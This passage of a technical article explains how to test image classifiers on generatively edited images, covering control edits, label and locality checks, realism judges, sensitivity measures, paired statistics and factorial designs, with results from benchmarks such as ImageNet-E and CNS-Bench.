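net drop = (A_original − A_edited) − (A_original − A_control) = A_control − A_edited

A stands for accuracy on each set. The original accuracy cancels, so a tester can compare accuracy on the edited images with accuracy on the control images. The table shows this comparison for the two background edits, in percentage points.

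| Model | Control drop | Busier background, measured | Busier background, net | Plainer background, measured | Plainer background, net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.0 | 13.4 | 11.4 | 7.3 | 5.3 |
| ViT-B | 0.8 | 8.4 | 7.6 | 5.3 | 4.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.7 | 4.9 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| CLIP | 4.9 | 15.3 | 10.4 | 11.6 | 6.7 |

CLIP looks more sensitive to busier backgrounds than ResNet-50 before the control's effect is subtracted, and less sensitive afterward. A comparison between models can therefore be wrong without the subtraction, even when the control's effect looks small next to the drops in accuracy.

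The subtraction is valid only if the process does as much damage without the edit as with it. It may do more with the edit, because an edit pushes the generator further from the original photograph. Prabhu and colleagues measured the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a statistical distance between two collections of images. The reconstructions were 13.6 from the original photographs, and the edited images were 55.4 from them. Much of that gap must come from the intended change, but some could come from artefacts that appear only when the caption changes, and the control can't reveal those.

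The control also has to match the edit. LANCE produces more usable images for some classes than others (many for swimming caps, few for hockey pucks), so its edited set has a different mix of classes from its control. In *ImageNet-E*, the λ = 0 control suits the background edits but not the size edits, because those cut the animal out and inpaint the hole. A better control for the size edits would cut the animal out and put it back at the same size in the same place.

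Position edits already have a good baseline, because they start from animals shrunk to 5% of the picture. ResNet-50 loses 21.3 points on these small animals before they are moved and 26.5 points afterward, so the move itself accounts for 5.2 points, about a fifth of the total loss. Without this baseline, position would look like one of the most damaging edits in the collection. For ConvNeXt-B, the move accounts for 2.9 of the 12.4 points lost.

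### Whether the label still holds

The most direct way to check labels is to ask people. Prabhu and colleagues showed 50 edited images, ten for each of the five caption elements, to 15 people from outside the project. The raters judged whether the original label was still plausible, which is a lenient standard, and said yes 95% of the time. The figure was 93% for background and style edits and 99% for attribute edits, but with ten pictures of each kind, the difference is less than one picture.

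The raters scored edit success, meaning whether the requested change appeared correctly, at 3.7 out of 5 overall. Background edits scored lowest, at 3.3, because the generator sometimes altered the wrong region.

Prabhu and colleagues checked 500 edited captions by hand and found that their word filter caught 98.4% of the edits it should have removed. The images need checking too, because even when a caption keeps the label, the generator may crop or redraw the labelled object so that the label no longer fits.

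People can't inspect hundreds of thousands of images, so large test sets need an automatic filter for out-of-class images, which no longer show the class in their label. To find a good filter, Dünkel and colleagues first needed images with reliable labels. They generated 24,000 images with snow and cartoon sliders and dropped every series whose unedited image was already faulty. They accepted the easy images automatically, mainly because several classifiers recognised them. Two annotators then labelled each of the remaining 2,700 as "class", "partial class properties" or "not class", and an image counted as out-of-class if either annotator chose "not class".

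The labels were much more reliable under mild edits. Dünkel and colleagues report in their supplement that 99.6% of the pictures clearly showed the class at a slider scale of 0.5, but only 71% did at 2.5. A label check on light snow is therefore weak evidence that the labels are still correct under heavy snow.

One filter for edited pictures combines four scores. Two use CLIP to measure how well the edited picture matches the texts "a picture of a [class]" and "a picture of a [class] in [shift]". The other two measure how similar the picture is to its unedited version, one using CLIP and the other using DINOv2, a model trained on images without labels or captions. The filter discards a picture if at least two scores are too low. It removed 88% of the pictures that no longer showed the intended class and 12% of the good ones. The usual filter, which uses only CLIP's match between picture and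 text, removed 90% and 36%, respectively.

Discarding good pictures can skew the test, even though a generator can always make more, because the filter doesn't discard them at random. A good picture with a low score is often one in which snow hides much of the animal, and a classifier tends to fail on those pictures too.

Take 1,000 snowy pictures, of which 900 still show the class. Say that a model gets 80% of these 900 right and none of the other 100. Say also that it misclassifies 37% of the good pictures that a filter discards, compared with 20% of good pictures in general. With the two filters' measured removal rates, the results are:

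| Filter | Good pictures kept | Bad pictures kept | Correct answers | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 100 | 720 | 72% |
| CLIP text match | 576 | 10 | 516 | 88% |
| Four scores | 792 | 12 | 652 | 81% |
| Perfect | 900 | 0 | 720 | 80% |

If the model scored 90% without snow, the real drop is 10 points. The measured drop would be 2 points with the CLIP filter and 18 with no filter. These numbers are invented, but Dünkel and colleagues saw the same pattern with a ResNet-50. Compared with the drop on the hand-labelled pictures, its accuracy drop was too large on the unfiltered pictures, too small after the CLIP filter, and about right after the four-score filter.

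A filter can also favour particular models. In the extreme case, using the tested model itself as the filter would keep only pictures that it recognises. Dünkel and colleagues kept ImageNet classifiers out of their filter to avoid this bias. However, they also tested several CLIP and DINOv2 models on the filtered set, and the filter may explain why some of those models' drops are small.

### How much of a drop wrong labels could explain

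Some wrong labels will survive any check, but a tester can put a limit on their effect. Let e be the share of edited images whose label no longer holds. Let v be the model's accuracy on the other images, and w the share of the wrongly labelled images on which it gives the old label anyway. The measured accuracy A is then

A = (1 − e) · v + e · w

and solving for the quantity of interest gives

v = (A − e · w) / (1 − e)

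On the LANCE images, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from about 80% to about 74%, a drop of 6 points. The raters put label consistency at 95%, so e is 0.05. In the worst case for the test, the model never gives the old label to a wrongly labelled image, so w is 0 and v is 0.74/0.95, or 77.9%. The real drop would then be 2.1 points, and wrong labels would explain the other 3.9. At the opposite extreme, w is 1, v is 72.6%, and the real drop is 7.4 points, so the wrong labels make the measured drop too small.

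This calculation assumes that the badly edited photographs were originally as easy for the model as the rest. Even if they were not, five bad edits in every hundred can account for at most 5 points of the drop, so at least 1 point must have another cause.

The raters' 5% estimate is too imprecise to rule out wrong labels as the cause of the entire 6-point drop. Wrong labels could explain all of it if e reached 1 − 74/80, or 7.5%, and two or three bad pictures in a sample of 50 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to about 15%. A larger sample gives a much tighter bound. Dünkel and colleagues had people check 300 images from their finished set and found three that were out-of-class. That puts the error rate below 3% with 95% confidence, and errors at that rate could explain at most 2.3 points of the same drop.

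The sample should come from the finished test set, since keeping only the images on which models fail raises the share of wrong labels. Labels that were already wrong in ImageNet matter less because they also lower accuracy on the original photographs, so they add little to the difference in accuracy between the original and edited images.

### Changes outside the target

When an editor replaces seagulls with pigeons, most of the changed pixels should lie where the birds are. Ding and colleagues check this automatically. A language model extracts the target object from the edit instruction. A detector and a segmentation model then outline the object in the original image, or in the edited image if the instruction was to add something. The program widens the outline slightly to allow for a changed border, which gives a mask M. It also aligns the edited image with the original before comparing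 them.

It counts a pixel as changed if its colour and edges differ enough, or if the local structure around it does. Then it calculates two shares:

r_in = changed pixels inside M / all pixels inside M

r_out = changed pixels outside M / all pixels outside M

The edit passes if r_in is above 10% and r_out is below 30%. The requirement on r_in catches edits that failed to appear, which would otherwise make a model look robust. Mild edits often have this problem. Dünkel and colleagues report that people who inspected the *CNS-Bench* images could clearly identify the intended shift in only 24% of images at a slider scale of 1, compared with 84% at 2.5.

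The 30% limit on r_out is generous. If the target fills 10% of the picture, the editor may change another 27% of the picture, almost three times the target's area, and still pass. A tester who wants to attribute a drop to one object would need a stricter limit.

Ding and colleagues compared the check with two annotators on 128 edits. It agreed with one annotator on 89.8% of them and with the other on 95.3%, while the annotators agreed with each other on 86.7%. The check's agreement is less impressive than it seems because most of the edits were good. One annotator accepted at least 100 of the 128 and the other at least 112, so a check that passed every edit would have agreed with them at least 78% and 87.5% of the time, respectively.

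A locality check that counts pixels also misses unwanted changes to the target itself, because they fall inside the mask. In one LANCE edit, changing "woman" to "lifeguard" in the caption also altered the person's apparent gender and added muscles. In another, changing "people" to "athletes" altered their apparent race. Prabhu and colleagues learned of the problem from their human raters, then looked through all 781 images and removed eight more.

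For a background edit, the tester can mask the labelled object and check that almost nothing inside the mask has changed. Weather and style edits are harder to check because they are supposed to change nearly every pixel. For these, a person or a vision-language model has to judge whether the same objects are still in the same places.

### Whether the image looks real

In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026) used three vision-language models for this check: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers started with 40 clear-day photographs from car-mounted cameras and added fog, rain, snow or night with six methods. Two were libraries of fixed image operations (imgaug and albumentations), and four were generative editors that follow instructions. Each model received every edited image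 beside its original. The models accepted an edit only if the condition looked real and the rest of the scene was intact. For comparison, they also judged 40 real photographs of each condition. The table gives acceptance rates.

| Source of the images | Fog | Night | All four conditions | All four, Gemini as only judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 99% | 100% | 96% | 99% |
| Qwen Image Edit Plus | 98% | 96% | 95% | 85% |
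| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 96% | 90% | 74% |
| GPT-Image-1 | 92% | 84% | 86% | 63% |
| Flux Kontext | 74% | 18% | 63% | 38% |
| imgaug | 62% | 16% | 26% | 1% |
| albumentations | 64% | 13% | 24% | 1% |

The fixed operations work acceptably for fog, which is mostly a loss of contrast, but fail at nearly everything else. Generative editing can fail too, as when Flux Kontext made its night scenes so dark that their content was hard to make out.

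Qwen's 95% is not quite comparable with the similar score for real photographs. The judges saw the real photographs alone and assessed only the weather, whereas edited images faced a stricter test because they also had to preserve the original. But an editor may produce heavier rain than a typical rainy photograph shows, and heavy rain is easier to accept as rain.

The judges also disagreed a good deal. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.69 between Claude and GPT-4o but only 0.37 between Claude and Gemini. Gemini accepted 99% of the real photographs but only 44% of the edited images, so it may have been the best of the three at noticing artefacts. If so, even Qwen's edits have visible faults about 15% of the time. The four generative editors ranked in the same order with or without Gemini, and Ruck and colleagues recommend using the rates to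 rank methods rather than as absolute measures of quality. They did not compare the judges' decisions with people's.

As a second measure, they represented every image as a vector x, using CLIP among other models, and calculated how far it lay from real photographs of the intended condition k:

d_rel(x) = d_k(x) − d_0(x)

Here d_k is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far x is from the average of the real photographs relative to how much those photographs vary in each direction. The term d_0 is the same distance computed for all four conditions together, and subtracting it removes what the road scenes have in common. The generative editors' average scores ranged from 46.5 for GPT-Image-1 to 99.9 for Flux Kontext, while the fixed operations averaged 201.5 and 299.6. Real photographs that Ruck and colleagues had set aside scored between 0.2 and 3.2.

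The generative editors do better on both measures, but the best editor depends on which measure is used. The results differ most for night edits, where the judges accepted 96% of the images from Qwen and Gemini although every method's distance was at least 65 times that of real photographs. Ruck and colleagues suspect that overall brightness and colour dominate the vectors. They looked at the images where the two measures differed most and found the judges' verdicts more convincing.

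Statistical checks can be useful for other kinds of edit. For *ImageNet-E* with random backgrounds, Li and colleagues report an FID of 15.6 from ImageNet, compared with 35.0 for an older set made by cutting and pasting. They also tried batch-norm adaptation, which recalculates some of a network's internal averages on the test images and usually raises accuracy on corrupted ones. On images with the busier backgrounds, it changed ResNet-50's accuracy from 79.34% to 79.33%. This suggests the editing did not shift the images' overall statistics much, though both checks could miss a faint seam around each animal.

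Even if an edited picture looks realistic, a classifier may not treat it as a photograph, because it may react to traces of the edit that neither people nor vision-language models notice. Only a control edit measures how the tested model itself reacts to them.

With the best editors, unintended changes to the scene may be a bigger problem than unrealistic images. Ruck and colleagues found that 97.5% of the judges' rejections of imgaug edits cited only an unrealistic look. For GPT-Image-1, 74% of rejections cited only altered scene content, as did 67% for Qwen, although Qwen had only about 25 rejections in 480 judgements. A tester who uses a strong editor and has time for one manual check should therefore compare each edited picture with its original and look for objects that have changed or disappeared.

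## Measuring sensitivity and comparing edit categories

A tester with a checked set of edited images can measure a model's sensitivity to edits in several ways, and the choice of measure can change which edit category looks worst. The table lists five common measures, where x is an original image, x′ is its edited version, y is the true class and f(x) is the model's answer. The model's confidence in the true class, p_y(x), is the probability it assigns to that class. E_s is the share of wrong answers at edit strength s, and E_0 is the share without an edit.

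| Measure | Formula | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | accuracy on x − accuracy on x′ | Gains that cancel losses |
| Absolute confidence change | average of abs( p_y(x) − p_y(x′) ) | Whether confidence rose or fell |
| Flip rate | share of pairs with f(x) ≠ f(x′) | Whether either answer was right |
| Relative corruption error | Σ (E_s − E_0) for the model / Σ (E_s − E_0) for a reference model | How accurate the model is overall |
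| Failure point | smallest s at which f(x_s) ≠ y | What happens at greater strengths |

The flip rate measures how often an edit changes a model's answer, so it can reveal losses and gains that cancel out and leave accuracy unchanged. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) used sequences of more than 30 frames in which a picture slowly tilts, brightens or slides sideways, and counted how often the answer changed from one frame to the next. Flip rates require no labels, but a change from one wrong answer to another counts as much as a change from a right answer to a wrong one.

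Failure points show how abruptly a model fails. Dünkel and colleagues found that failures accumulate gradually as snow deepens, whereas most failures under the cartoon style occur at a slider scale of about 1.5. They suggest that models may start to answer "comic book", an ImageNet class. Some images have no failure point because the model still classifies them correctly at the highest strength. Leaving these images out of the average failure point would make the model look weaker than it is, so a tester should report how many there are.

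### When confidence and accuracy disagree

Absolute confidence change counts an improvement as if it were harm. Here are four invented image pairs, two with a background edit and two with a size edit:

| Edit | Confidence before | Confidence after | Answer before | Answer after | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.30 | 0.90 | wrong | right | 0.60 |
| Background | 0.90 | 0.60 | right | right | 0.30 |
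| Size | 0.55 | 0.40 | right | wrong | 0.15 |
| Size | 0.80 | 0.70 | right | right | 0.10 |

In this example, the signed average change in confidence moves in the same direction as accuracy. The background edits raised average confidence by 0.15 and accuracy from one right answer to two, while the size edits lowered average confidence by 0.125 and accuracy from two right answers to one. The average absolute change ignores direction, so it makes the background edits look more than three times as damaging as the size edits (0.45 versus 0.125).

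Prabhu and colleagues rank the LANCE categories by absolute change, so their ranking shows how strongly models react to each category, not how much harm it does.

An absolute measure also includes random variation that would cancel out in a signed average. If regenerating a picture raises confidence by 0.05 half the time and lowers it by 0.05 the other half, the signed average is zero and the absolute average is 0.05. A tester who uses the absolute measure should report it for the control edits too.

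Confidence is also hard to compare across models because they differ in calibration, which is how closely confidence matches accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich avoided class probabilities for this reason. Within a single model, signed confidence change is still useful because it can reveal a weakness before any answers change.

### Models that start from different accuracies

A model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 80% and one whose accuracy falls from 60% to 50% both drop 10 points, but the first loses a ninth of its accuracy and the second loses a sixth. Relative corruption error instead accounts for some corruptions being harder than others. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's increase in errors by the increase for AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition. A value of 1 means the model lost as much accuracy as AlexNet.

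By this measure, they found almost no progress from AlexNet to the ResNets, even though ResNet-50's error rates on corrupted images averaged only 77% of AlexNet's. ResNet-50 was better on corrupted images mainly because it was better on all images. Similarly, in Dünkel and colleagues' results, ConvNeXt-B averages 89% accuracy across the slider scales, compared with 87% for DeiT3-B, a vision transformer with a newer training recipe. But its relative corruption error is worse, 0.69 against 0.61, because its accuracy starts higher and falls further.

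Relative corruption error is a poor guide to which edit category lowers accuracy most. It divides a model's drop in accuracy by AlexNet's, which removes much of the difference between categories, so a value of 1 for both fog and snow can represent very different drops. The ratio also becomes unstable when an edit barely lowers AlexNet's accuracy.

In 2022, Ruiz and colleagues took another approach, counterfactual simulation testing, for their rendered kitchen scenes. They needed to compare convolutional ConvNeXt networks with Swin transformers, but the two families differed in how well they recognised rendered objects at all. They therefore chose an easy reference view for each variation and counted only the scenes that a model recognised in that view:

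share kept = scenes right in both views / scenes right in the reference view

Suppose one model recognises 900 of 1,000 objects in the reference view and still recognises 720 of those 900 from above. Another recognises 600 in the reference view and still recognises 510 of those from above. The first still recognises 80% and the second 85%, so the second is more stable, although it recognises fewer objects from either angle.

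Ruiz and colleagues compared five pairs of ConvNeXt and Swin networks, each pair matched in size and similar in ImageNet accuracy. They counted an answer as correct if the true class was among the network's top five predictions. ConvNeXt kept more correct answers when the object turned, and usually when it shrank. Swin did slightly better when another object hid most of the view. Larger networks and larger training sets helped both families, but even the best network kept only about 73% of its correct answers when the camera moved from 45 degrees to directly overhead.

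The comparison is not completely fair, because each model faces its own selection of scenes. A model that recognises only 600 objects has probably kept the easier ones. A tester can check for this by repeating the calculation on the scenes that both models recognised. (Effective robustness, another measure, instead compares a model's accuracy under a shift with what its held-out accuracy would predict.)

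### Pairing each edit with its original

Suppose a tester runs a model on 1,000 original photographs and on edited versions of 1,000 different photographs. If the second group contains more cluttered scenes, accuracy will fall even if the edits have no effect. Comparing each edited photograph with its own original removes this source of error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares this to exams, where a ten-point gap between two candidates is stronger evidence if both took the same exam.

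Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the gain in precision for two language models that answer the same n questions. The same formula applies to one vision model and two versions of n photographs:

variance of paired drop = variance of unpaired drop − 2 · Cov(score before, score after) / n

The covariance is positive if photographs that were easy before the edit tend to stay easy afterward, as they nearly always do. The stronger this tendency, the fewer images the tester needs.

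To test whether a drop is more than chance, the tester sorts the pairs into four groups. This invented example shows 1,000 photographs before and after a snow edit:

| | Right with snow | Wrong with snow |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without snow** | 860 | 60 |
| **Wrong without snow** | 25 | 55 |

Accuracy falls from 92% to 88.5%. The 915 pairs in which the model was right twice or wrong twice contribute nothing to this difference. It comes entirely from the 85 discordant pairs, in which only one of the two answers is right. If snow had no effect on accuracy, each discordant pair would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like a coin toss. McNemar's test, published in 1947, measures how far the counts depart from an even split. With b losses and c gains, the statistic is

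(b − c)² / (b + c) = (60 − 25)² / 85 = 14.4

Values above 3.84 occur by chance less than 5% of the time, and a value of at least 14.4 has a probability of about 0.00015. With fewer than about 25 discordant pairs, the tester should instead calculate the exact coin-toss probability.

The margin of error for the drop also depends on the discordant pairs. If ψ is their share of all pairs and δ is the drop, the standard error is √((ψ − δ²)/n), here 0.92 points. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 3.5 ± 1.8 points. Treating the two accuracies as independent would widen the margin to 2.6 points. Ignoring the pairing can inflate the margin even more. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) describes typical comparisons of language models in which it would overstate the uncertainty by a factor of 2.2.

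The number of pairs to collect follows from a formula that *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) applies to the replacement of deployed models:

n ≥ ( z_α √ψ + z_β √(ψ − δ²) )² / δ²

For a 5% risk of a false alarm in either direction, z_α is 1.96, and for an 80% chance of detecting a real drop, z_β is 0.84. With ψ at 8.5% and δ at 3.5 points, the tester needs about 540 photographs and their edits. Two separate sets would need about 1,130 images each, or roughly twice as many images in total. Detecting a one-point drop with the same ψ would take about 6,700 pairs.

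Kübler and colleagues recommend removing test items whose results are unlikely to change, since they make the test larger without adding evidence. This is sensible for detecting whether an edit does any harm, but it would exaggerate the drop in performance because the remaining photographs are the ones most easily affected.

### How precise the LANCE results are

The accuracies that Prabhu and colleagues print for ResNet-50 correspond to 460 right answers on 576 originals (79.9%) and 578 on 781 edits (74.0%). The 576 are probably the photographs with at least one usable edit. If the two sets were independent, the standard error of the 5.8-point drop would be

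√( 0.799 × 0.201 / 576 + 0.740 × 0.260 / 781 ) = 2.3 points

The 95% interval would then run from about 1 to 10 points. A paired analysis would narrow it, but Prabhu and colleagues do not report the number of discordant pairs. The table is based on the assumptions that 15% of pairs are discordant and that the drop is the same in each category.

They also don't report the number of images in each category. An even split would put 156 edits in each, but about 40% of their edited captions changed the background and only 10% changed the style, so the table also covers the case where the images follow those proportions.

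| Edited images | Number | Unpaired margin | Paired margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | 781 | ±4.5 points | ±2.7 points |
| Background, estimated from captions | 309 | ±5.9 | ±4.3 |
| One category in an even split | 156 | ±7.6 | ±6.0 |
| Style, estimated from captions | 75 | ±10.5 | ±8.7 |

The overall drop is unlikely to be due to sampling error alone, but a drop of 5.8 points in a category of 156 images would be consistent with no effect. Ranking the categories is even harder, because the difference between the drops in two categories of 156 images each has a margin of error of about 8.5 points, even after pairing.

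These margins are slightly too narrow because some edits share an original. Miller's remedy is to calculate clustered standard errors. Let d be 1 for a lost answer, −1 for a gained one and 0 for no change, with average d̄. The tester adds up the deviations within each photograph before squaring them:

standard error = (1/n) · √( Σ over photographs of ( Σ over its edits of (d − d̄) )² )

For LANCE, with 1.4 edits per photograph, the correction should widen the overall margin by no more than about a fifth. The correction matters much more for *ImageNet-E*, which has eleven versions of each photograph. If d has a correlation of 0.3 between versions, the variance of the average over all eleven is 1 + 10 × 0.3 = 4 times the naive figure, so the margin doubles.

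Five categories also allow ten pairwise comparisons. If each has a 5% risk of a false alarm and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Holm's correction keeps that chance to at most 5%. The tester compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies such a correction to every comparison it runs, including those the user might not report.

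### Matching edit strength

Even with enough images, a ranking of edit categories means little if one edit is mild and another extreme. Across the 14 shifts in *CNS-Bench*, ResNet-50 loses an average of 2 points at a slider scale of 1, 11 at 2 and 18 at 2.5. A tester could therefore make snow look more harmful than cartoon style, or the reverse, by choosing the scales. Edit strength can also change the ranking of models. Dünkel and colleagues found that a standard ViT did better than its rivals under a light painting style but worse under a strong one.

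To rank categories, the tester needs a common scale of edit strength, so that a given amount of snow can be matched to a given reduction in size. One option is to adjust each edit until people who see the pictures briefly misclassify the same share of them. This fits the usual purpose of a robustness test, since a model's failures are less of a concern on images that people also find hard. But people handle many edits almost perfectly. If nobody has trouble with either a sculpture of a monkey or a monkey that fills 5% of the frame, human error rates cannot be used to tell whether the two edits are equally strong. Collecting people's answers is also expensive.

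Embedding distance takes much less work to measure. An edit's strength is one minus the cosine similarity between the vectors that a model such as CLIP or DINOv2 produces for the original and edited images. Dünkel and colleagues' filter already uses these cosines, so matching edits on them would require little extra work. But the distance depends on the features the embedding model learned to represent. A change of style may move the vector a long way while a change of position hardly moves it, regardless of how much each change matters to people. And if the tested classifier resembles the embedding model, matching on distance could remove some of the differences in sensitivity that the tester wants to measure.

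The third possibility is to match edits by how often they occur in real use. For example, a tester could use a sample of a warehouse camera's pictures to find the object size that only 5% of pictures fall below and the amount of dust that only 5% exceed. The tester could then compare how much accuracy drops under these two equally rare conditions. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness similarly, as average accuracy over corruptions weighted by their real-world frequency, although their published score weights every corruption equally. Estimating frequencies requires pictures from the place of use, and the resulting ranking may not hold elsewhere. Frequencies are also hard to estimate for unusual combinations, such as schnauzers pulling a sled.

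For a particular application, frequency seems the best choice because it relates the test to actual losses. For a general claim about a model, human difficulty is easier to defend, at least for edits strong enough to give people trouble. Embedding distance works better as a rough check that one category's edits are not far stronger than another's. If none of these is practical, the tester should plot accuracy against strength for each category and not rank the categories.

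### Varying several factors together

All the tests so far change one thing at a time, so they can miss failures that occur only when changes are combined. This limit mattered when Ruiz and colleagues moved the camera around an object, because the lighting on the object changed along with the view. ConvNeXt's advantage was larger in this test than when only the object turned, so they inferred that ConvNeXt also handles lighting changes better. Their images pair every view with 27 kinds of lighting, which would allow a direct test, but they averaged over the lighting.

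A factorial design tests combinations deliberately. In the simplest version, the tester makes four versions of each photograph. Suppose the accuracies are these:

| | Original size | Small object |
|---|---|---|
| **No snow** | 92% | 86% |
| **Snow** | 88% | 67% |

Snow alone lowers the score by 4 points and small size alone lowers it by 6, but together they lower it by 25, which is 15 more than the sum of their separate effects. This extra drop is the interaction, calculated as the effect of snow on small objects minus its effect on objects of the original size: (67 − 86) − (88 − 92) = −15. An image with a combined edit may pass through the editor twice, in which case its control should too. Otherwise the tester could mistake accumulated artefacts for an interaction.

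Five factors, each either edited or not, give 32 combinations. A fractional factorial design uses only some of them, chosen so that the main effects (the average effects of single factors) can still be estimated under certain assumptions. However, some effects can no longer be told apart. For example, a design with eight combinations might include the weather edit exactly when size and background are both edited or both unedited. If small objects on new backgrounds are especially hard, the result will look like an effect of weather.

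Sarkar (2026), in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, proposes fractional designs for testing vision models and gives an eight-combination plan for five factors. *Tables of 2^(k-p) Fractional Factorial Designs* lists this plan as resolution III, which mixes main effects with two-factor interactions, whereas Sarkar classes it as resolution IV, which would keep them separate. Eight combinations are enough for a resolution IV design with four factors, but Rocke (2025), in *Fractional Factorial Designs*, shows that its two-factor interactions are still mixed with each other in pairs. With five factors, a suitable set of 16 combinations separates all the main effects and two-factor interactions if interactions among three or more factors are negligible.

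Sarkar's experiments used larger sets of test images, in which the factors were balanced, instead of the eight-combination plan. They used a one-way analysis of variance for each factor. This analysis calculates F, the ratio of the variation in the model's average loss between settings of the factor to the variation in loss within each setting. Loss is a numerical penalty for bad predictions, and F is about 1 if the factor has no effect.

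In the first experiment, a small network learned to classify simple shapes from 30,000 images with two planted faults. Squares always appeared on the left, ellipses in the middle and hearts on the right, and the training images covered only 5 of 40 orientations. On 5,000 balanced images, F was 45.9 for orientation, clearly exposing that fault. F was 2.1 for horizontal position, lower than the 5.8 for size, which had no planted fault. The values for position and size were both statistically significant. By Sarkar's stated rule, size should also count as a shortcut, but the results table does not label it as one.

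The value for position is probably low because a network that judges shapes by their position will be right about a third of the time wherever the shape appears, so its average loss hardly varies with position. The fault is an interaction between shape and position, which a one-way analysis cannot isolate. Sarkar acknowledges that settings with many interactions may require analyzing several factors together.

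Further training on 3,000 images chosen to correct the two faults raised accuracy from 49.9% to 79.0%. Images chosen at random from the full balanced collection raised it to 82.4%, so using the diagnosis to choose images did not improve on random selection in this case. Sarkar treats the random images as an ideal reference because a developer may not have a balanced collection.

In a second experiment, a network that outlined objects in rendered scenes showed what Sarkar calls sensitivity transfer. Training it to ignore the background and the direction of the light reduced F for background complexity from 89.8 to 9.8, but F for camera angle rose from 2.2 to 134.5. The average overlap between predicted and true regions was nevertheless 0.998 out of 1 after the training. F is a ratio, so it can be very large even when the losses are tiny. Testers should therefore report the drop in accuracy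 for each factor beside its F.

The last experiment used a faulty generator that also changed an object's size whenever it changed the style. F for style rose from 2.4 to 7.1, while F for size fell from 11.4 to 3.6. An image editor with the same fault would make a model look sensitive to style when it was partly reacting to size. Sarkar could recognise the problem by comparing the results with those from a generator without the fault, but a tester who edits photographs usually has no such generator.

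## Which edits hurt image classifiers most

No category of edit is the worst in every test. Strong classifiers lose the most accuracy when an object appears very small or is seen from above, or when someone has chosen or computed a background to mislead them. Ordinary changes of place, weather or light usually reduce average accuracy less, though they can reduce it severely for a particular class.

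Most of the figures date from 2023 and describe even older models. Two works from 2026 add newer models and other kinds of edit. *Evaluating the Robustness of Vision Foundation Models on an ImageNet Class-Subset* (Leinberger, 2026) tests models on 3D objects placed in scenes built with the game software Unreal Engine 5, changing one factor at a time. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) uses photographs with altered backgrounds to study classifiers made from image generators. The six tests differ considerably in content.

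| Test | Year | Images | Classes | Edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prabhu and colleagues (LANCE) | 2023 | 781 edited photographs | 15 for which models rely heavily on context | Five caption elements |
| Li and colleagues (*ImageNet-E*) | 2023 | 47,872 edited photographs | 373 kinds of animal | Background, size, position, rotation |
| Vendrow and colleagues | 2023 | Generated images | ImageNet classes, fewer for difficult edits | 23 changes of place, weather, light, colour, company and style |
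| Dünkel and colleagues (*CNS-Bench*) | 2025 | 192,168 generated images | 100 | Eight styles, six kinds of weather or dust |
| Leinberger | 2026 | Rendered images, 160 for each setting | Objects matched to ImageNet classes | Camera, material, background, light, fog |
| Fathi and colleagues | 2026 | Photographs with new backgrounds | 20 | Four new backgrounds, and no background |

### Backgrounds

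*ImageNet-E* has the most complete figures for comparing edits, because every edit starts from the same 4,352 photographs. Before editing, ResNet-50 classifies 92.7% of them correctly and ConvNeXt-B classifies 96.4%. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model loses after each edit.

| Edit | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B |
|---|---|---|
| Plainer background | 7.3 | 3.8 |
| Busier background | 13.4 | 4.9 |
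| Background from another ImageNet picture | 13.3 | 6.0 |
| Adversarial background | 29.9 | 16.5 |
| Animal as large as the frame allows | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Animal at 10% of the picture | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Animal at 8% | 10.5 | 3.4 |
| Animal at 5% | 21.3 | 9.5 |
| Animal at 5%, in a random position | 26.5 | 12.4 |
| Random rotation | 25.1 | 13.0 |

The adversarial background hurt all 16 models in Li and colleagues' main comparison the most. They computed it against a classifier that came with their diffusion software, not against the models they tested. A background that misleads one classifier therefore tends to mislead others too. But the 29.9-point drop is close to a worst case, and it doesn't measure how often real animals appear against such backgrounds.

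A background can also mislead a classifier without being computed to do so. When Li and colleagues put the animals on strong regular patterns, ResNet-50 lost 27.6 points on a checkerboard, 28.4 on the eight Chinese trigrams, 29.8 on stripes and 35.5 on leopard print. Leopard print may have hurt most partly because "leopard" is an ImageNet class, so the pattern is evidence for a wrong class as well as a distraction.

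The wrong answers often describe the background. ResNet-50 changed its answer for a night snake to "spider web" when the background was busier. Heat maps of the regions that contributed most to each answer shifted from the snake to its surroundings. Another model classified a goldfish on the trigram pattern as a dishwasher, and Li and colleagues suspect that the pattern looked like dishes.

Some classes lose much more accuracy than others. Accuracy on black widow spiders fell by 47% when the images were edited, while squirrel monkeys, which usually appear among branches and leaves, lost much less. Li and colleagues conclude that animals usually photographed against simple backgrounds are more vulnerable. This fits the idea that a model learns to handle clutter only where its training pictures contain it. The class figures are rough, though, because a class needed only 15 photographs to be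 included, and a 47% drop in a class that small would be about seven photographs.

The result also holds beyond animals, the only subjects in the main set. On a larger set of 10,919 photographs from 919 classes, ResNet-50 lost 16.5 points to background edits and 25.0 when the object filled 5% of the picture. Both losses are larger than in the main set, but some of the increase may come from poor edits, because the larger set includes the classes that Li and colleagues left out of *ImageNet-E* to protect its quality.

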